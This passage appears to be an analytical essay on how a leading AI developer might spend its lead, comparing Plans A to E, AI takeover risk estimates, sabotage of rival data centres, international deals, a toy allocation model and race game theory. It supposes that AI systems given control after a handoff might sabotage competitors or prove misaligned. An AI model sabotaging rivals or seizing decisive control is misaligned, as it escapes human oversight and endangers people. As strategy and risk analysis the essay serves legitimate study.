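| Plan | Who is willing to make sacrifices | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | about 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
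| C | The leading company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside the leading company | almost none |
| E | Almost nobody | none |

He estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. After weighing each plan's likelihood and risk, he recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, where a lot depends on a company's own leaders and staff.

The AI Futures Project uses the same letters for its plans, but its Plan B includes an attack on rivals. In Marsh's version, the US government builds a lead of at least a year and spends it on automated alignment research. Meanwhile, it cooperates with willing AI projects and sabotages the others, such as Chinese ones.

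*AI 2040*, published in July 2026, keeps that combination. Kokotajlo explains in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that under Plan C the United States slows down by a few months at most, because any more would let China win. Plan B adds sabotage to hold China back. (Marsh uses "burn the lead" as another name for Plan B, while Kokotajlo uses it for Plan C.)

*AI 2040* tells a short story about each plan. In the one for Plan B, negotiations fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance. The president takes control of all American AI development, and cyberattacks on Chinese data centres escalate to physical strikes. By 2031, analysts expect China to reach superintelligence within the year, and the president has to choose between handing control to superhuman AIs and going to war. The scenario's writers would advise the president to reject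 both. One of them wrote in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement that these stories are less detailed than the main one and end ambiguously, so they are a poor source of durations.

The slowdowns in *AI 2027*, of 25% and later 40%, give a rough idea of how much time the sabotage might add. If a rival 12 months behind slowed down that much from the first day, it would catch up after

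12 / (1 − 0.25) = 16 months

12 / (1 − 0.40) = 20 months

The sabotage would therefore add four to eight months, provided that it continued without pause and China didn't respond with force. Even 20 months is far short of Plan A's decade, and a developer with a three-month lead would gain only one or two months from the same slowdowns.

### Burning the lead or giving it away

Slowing down may use up less of the lead than it seems to. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so China would slow down too if the United States did. For the same reason, a follower six months behind in Gan's model needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If a company's security is so bad that its rival advances mainly by stealing from it, the company loses almost none of its lead by slowing down early. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest in their alignment roadmap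 that American companies in this position might advance only as fast as China could on its own. This wouldn't help against other American companies, which do their own research and are usually closer behind.

A developer that uses its lead for safety work still has to deal with its rivals afterwards. In the roadmap, the developer leaves this to the AI systems that take over after the handoff. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest these systems could give competitors an alignment method, stay ahead of them, get governments to regulate them, or sabotage them. Using the lead for safety may therefore only postpone a decisive act until AI systems are in charge. About a month of the lead would then be left, if the company has kept the suggested reserve.

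Giving the method away is the most peaceful of these options, but competitors would use it only if it added little expense or delay. Kokotajlo doubts that safety can be free, comparing it to seat belts and airbags, which make a car more expensive. He expects that developers can't build an aligned superintelligence at maximum speed. A competitor in a hurry might therefore refuse a method that added three months to its training.

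The roadmap also considers stopping capability work and letting a competitor take the lead. The company could then put all its resources into safety and offer the results to whichever developer hands over to AI. Giving up the lead would also show governments that it took the danger seriously. Greenblatt and Larsen think the new leader might well fail to apply the safety methods properly, though they warn that a company could accept this argument because it suits its own interests. They also expect chief executives to resist strongly. A company only 84 days ahead would be giving up less than it seems, since it would probably lose first place within three months anyway.

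The roadmap has two other options for a developer that doesn't trust its AI enough for a handoff. One is whole brain emulation, which would take years. The other is to keep making AI more capable for as long as people can control it, then use it to gain a military advantage and, through it, more time. This second option is close to a decisive act, and Greenblatt and Larsen say it works much better with more time and more government support.

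### Using the lead to negotiate

A lead can help a developer's government get an agreement. Marsh points out that a country expecting to lose the race has a strong incentive to push for a deal. That incentive weakens as the country catches up, so a leader that plans to negotiate should start early.

Marsh thinks the first deal could be modest. The United States and China would tell each other about their AI progress and inspect each other's large data centres, without limiting what either could build. Governments could start work now on a register of AI chips and on equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. The leader's own AI systems could help design better ways to check compliance and demonstrate the dangers to sceptical officials. None of this requires the leader to stop improving its system, so the early stages of negotiation might use very little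 of the lead.

A deal like Plan A would eventually use up the whole lead, because developers would publish their research so that other companies and countries could catch up. The world would also keep adding chips, so if the deal collapsed, the race would resume faster than before. Plan A would therefore let each side destroy the chips that the other has added since the deal. For example, the United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. That could restore the old balance of computing power, but everyone would still have the published research.

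### Why AI Futures prefers a deal to sabotage

Marsh argues that sabotage gains much less time than a deal and could plausibly lead to a third world war. He thinks the risk of a takeover by AI or by people would be about half as high under Plan A as under Plan B.

One of his reasons is that it is unclear how a race under Plan B would end. The United States could build a decisive strategic advantage and impose its will on China, or hand control to superhuman AIs that might be misaligned. China might realise what was coming and escalate first. Or the two could make a deal after all. A government that chose sabotage to avoid bargaining might then have to bargain anyway, and from a worse position, because more would be at stake and each side would have had years to make chips that the other couldn't track.

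Plan B also concentrates power. Marsh expects leaders to claim that they must keep the best models for themselves for strategic reasons, which would make it easier for them to amass power. Kokotajlo says a president couldn't realistically use nuclear weapons to become a dictator at home, whereas superintelligence would be useful in domestic politics as well as against foreign enemies.

The AI Futures Project puts the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo gives a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. The project also takes a complete shutdown of AI development seriously, and one of its staff wrote that a shutdown might be better than Plan A.

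Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a president can't simply impose such a plan, because private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, and courts rule on property and constitutional claims. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought drastic action was more likely than Friedman does. AI companies are unpopular, and the reader expected that a government might use its existing powers to take them over.

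Friedman's objection also applies to Plan B, since the president would have to bring rival American companies together to build a one-year lead. It applies less to the sabotage itself, because a president can order a covert operation with the help of a few agencies, whereas a ten-year agreement has to last through several elections. Sabotage could therefore be easier to start, even if a deal would be much better.

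### When no deal is available

Preferring a deal is little help if the other side refuses one. A leader in that position could make its own system safe and still see a careless rival build a dangerous one a few months later. If the leader is sure this will happen, a risky act may be better than none. Kokotajlo says a government could treat Plan B as a backup in case negotiations fail.

Marsh also ranks Plan B above Plans C and D, even though he calls sabotage a terrible option. His Plan B also includes a longer lead and a government that takes the danger seriously, so he isn't endorsing sabotage by itself. He thinks that without government oversight, at least one laboratory would almost certainly rush into building misaligned superintelligence, and the risk of war with China might be no lower than under Plan B.

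Being able to act may also make the act unnecessary. If the United States could pool its companies' computing power or sabotage foreign data centres, China would do worse without a deal and have more reason to accept one. Marsh is wary of such preparations because they could make racing more attractive to the United States and frighten China into preparing an attack of its own.

It is hard to know that there is no alternative. While the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, the philosopher Bertrand Russell thought it obvious that, if matters drifted, its quarrel with the Soviet Union would continue until both had plenty of bombs, and that an atomic war would follow. Both countries built large arsenals, but they never fought that war. The world may have been lucky, but anyone who had started a preventive war because of Russell's forecast would have been trying to avoid an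 atomic war that didn't happen.

### A toy allocation

A simple example shows how the choice depends on the length of the lead and on what else might stop the rivals. Suppose that x months of safety work succeed with probability

1 − e^(−x/6)

The chance is 39% after three months, 63% after six and 86% after twelve, so each extra month adds less than the one before. Suppose that x months of work on the act follow the same curve, and that the developer needs both to succeed. It then does best to give half its lead to each. With leads of 6 and 24 months, the chances of joint success are

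(1 − e^(−3/6))² = 0.15

(1 − e^(−12/6))² = 0.75

If the developer spends the whole lead on safety, the safety work succeeds with probability 63% or 98%. But the developer also needs something else to deal with its rivals, such as a treaty, regulation or the rivals' own caution, and the chance of that is q. With a 6-month lead, the act is the better choice if 0.15 > 0.63 × q, so q must be below about 0.24.

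| Lead | Half on each: both succeed | All on safety: safety succeeds | The act is better if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 days | 4% | 37% | 0.11 |
| 6 months | 15% | 63% | 0.24 |
| 12 months | 40% | 86% | 0.46 |
| 24 months | 75% | 98% | 0.76 |

A long lead favours the act because the first year of safety work achieves most of what such work can, so the developer gains more by spending the second year on the act. With a short lead, the developer can't spare time from safety work.

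The curves are invented. The example also assumes that a failed act causes no war and leaves the world no worse off than any other failure, though a developer that chooses the act still gives up the chance q. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | 6-month lead: act better if q is below | 24-month lead: act better if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| A failed act leaves the chance q intact | 0.39 | 0.86 |
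| A failed act does a tenth as much harm as success does good | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| The first eight months of work on the act achieve nothing | never | 0.55 |
| Both jobs can use the whole lead | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Both curves rise four times more slowly | 0.06 | 0.24 |

The harm from a failed act matters most when the lead is short, because the act then fails about 61% of the time, compared with 14% when the lead is long. The row with eight wasted months uses the middle value for setting up controls without rivals' consent. That row is more realistic than the smooth curve, because a half-built factory or inspection system may not stop any rivals.

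The slow curves are closer to Kokotajlo's view that alignment will probably take more than a year, and that even a decade might not be enough if people did all the research themselves. With these curves, a 24-month lead helps no more than a 6-month lead did with the earlier ones, and the developer will probably fail whether it spends the lead on safety or on the act.

Nobody knows how the likelihood of solving alignment rises with the years spent on it. In a debate between supporters of Plan A and of a full shutdown, one supporter of Plan A said this was the question that mattered. The supporter was trying to survey the researchers whose judgement they most respected, and expected years or decades to help a lot. Some advocates of a shutdown think current methods would fail however long developers worked on them. If they're right, spending a lead on either safety work or the act would do little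 good.

The AI Futures Project gives Plan A a 5% to 20% chance. For a developer with a 6-month lead, a q in that range would favor splitting the lead over spending it all on safety, since it is below 0.24. But at q = 0.2, splitting the lead succeeds 15% of the time and spending it all on safety 13%, a difference far too small to trust. q may also be higher than this forecast of what governments will do, because a leader that used its position to push for a deal might improve the odds, and rivals could stop for other reasons.

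### Why leaders race instead

Developers may not make the best use of their lead if they fear what their rivals will do. In a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, developers can choose any level of safety, but competition pushes them to skimp on it. Knowing too much about one another's progress makes a catastrophe more likely in the model.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, builds on that work by modeling two states that can either race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, a catastrophe is a loss of C, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends on the capability gap, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how sure both states are that anyone can build superintelligence.

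The basic logic is visible in a simplified case. Suppose the state that is behind gets nothing unless it wins, and can win only by racing. Racing is worthwhile if

0.85 − 0.15C > 0

This holds as long as C is below about 5.7, so the state should race unless a catastrophe would be nearly six times as bad as victory would be good. If the leader is so far ahead that it would win even after pausing, it gets 1 by pausing and less than 0.85 by racing, so it should pause. Two states that fear catastrophe equally can therefore make opposite choices if their leads differ.

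In the full model, two states that are almost level both race unless they fear catastrophe enough, even if they expect the race to end in ruin. If both fear it enough, both pause. In a middle range, each would pause if it trusted the other to do so. Sometimes the leader pauses while the state behind it races to overtake, so a leader that plans to spend its lead on safety may give its rival an opening.

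Roussel and colleagues find that a pause is easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage. A credible plan for a decisive act raises that advantage, because a rival that came second would lose everything. If the rival learned of the plan, q could therefore fall even if the act were never carried out.

The model leaves out sabotage, so it can't show whether acting is better than pausing. It also measures the leader's advantage by a mixture of computing power, research progress and national wealth, rather than in months. And it has only two players, whereas an American company that paused because of China would still have American competitors a few months behind.

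### What companies have said about giving up a lead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge in the version that took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In effect, Anthropic would give up lead time for safety only if it had a significant lead. Recent leads between companies have lasted a median of 84 days, so that condition might rarely hold.

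Seven months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and gain "an extra year or two". On the toy curve, one extra year would raise the chance that safety work succeeds from 63% to 95% for a developer that would otherwise have had six months. Amodei wanted companies to let in outside evaluators, coordinate the pace of progress and seek global cooperation. Anthropic committed to only the first of these on its own, which takes up much less of its lead than slowing down would.

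Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei and promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). If the leading companies slowed down equally, they would use up only their lead over developers outside the agreement, not their leads over each other. Kokotajlo expects the Chinese developers to slow down as well. But Meta might stay out, because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).
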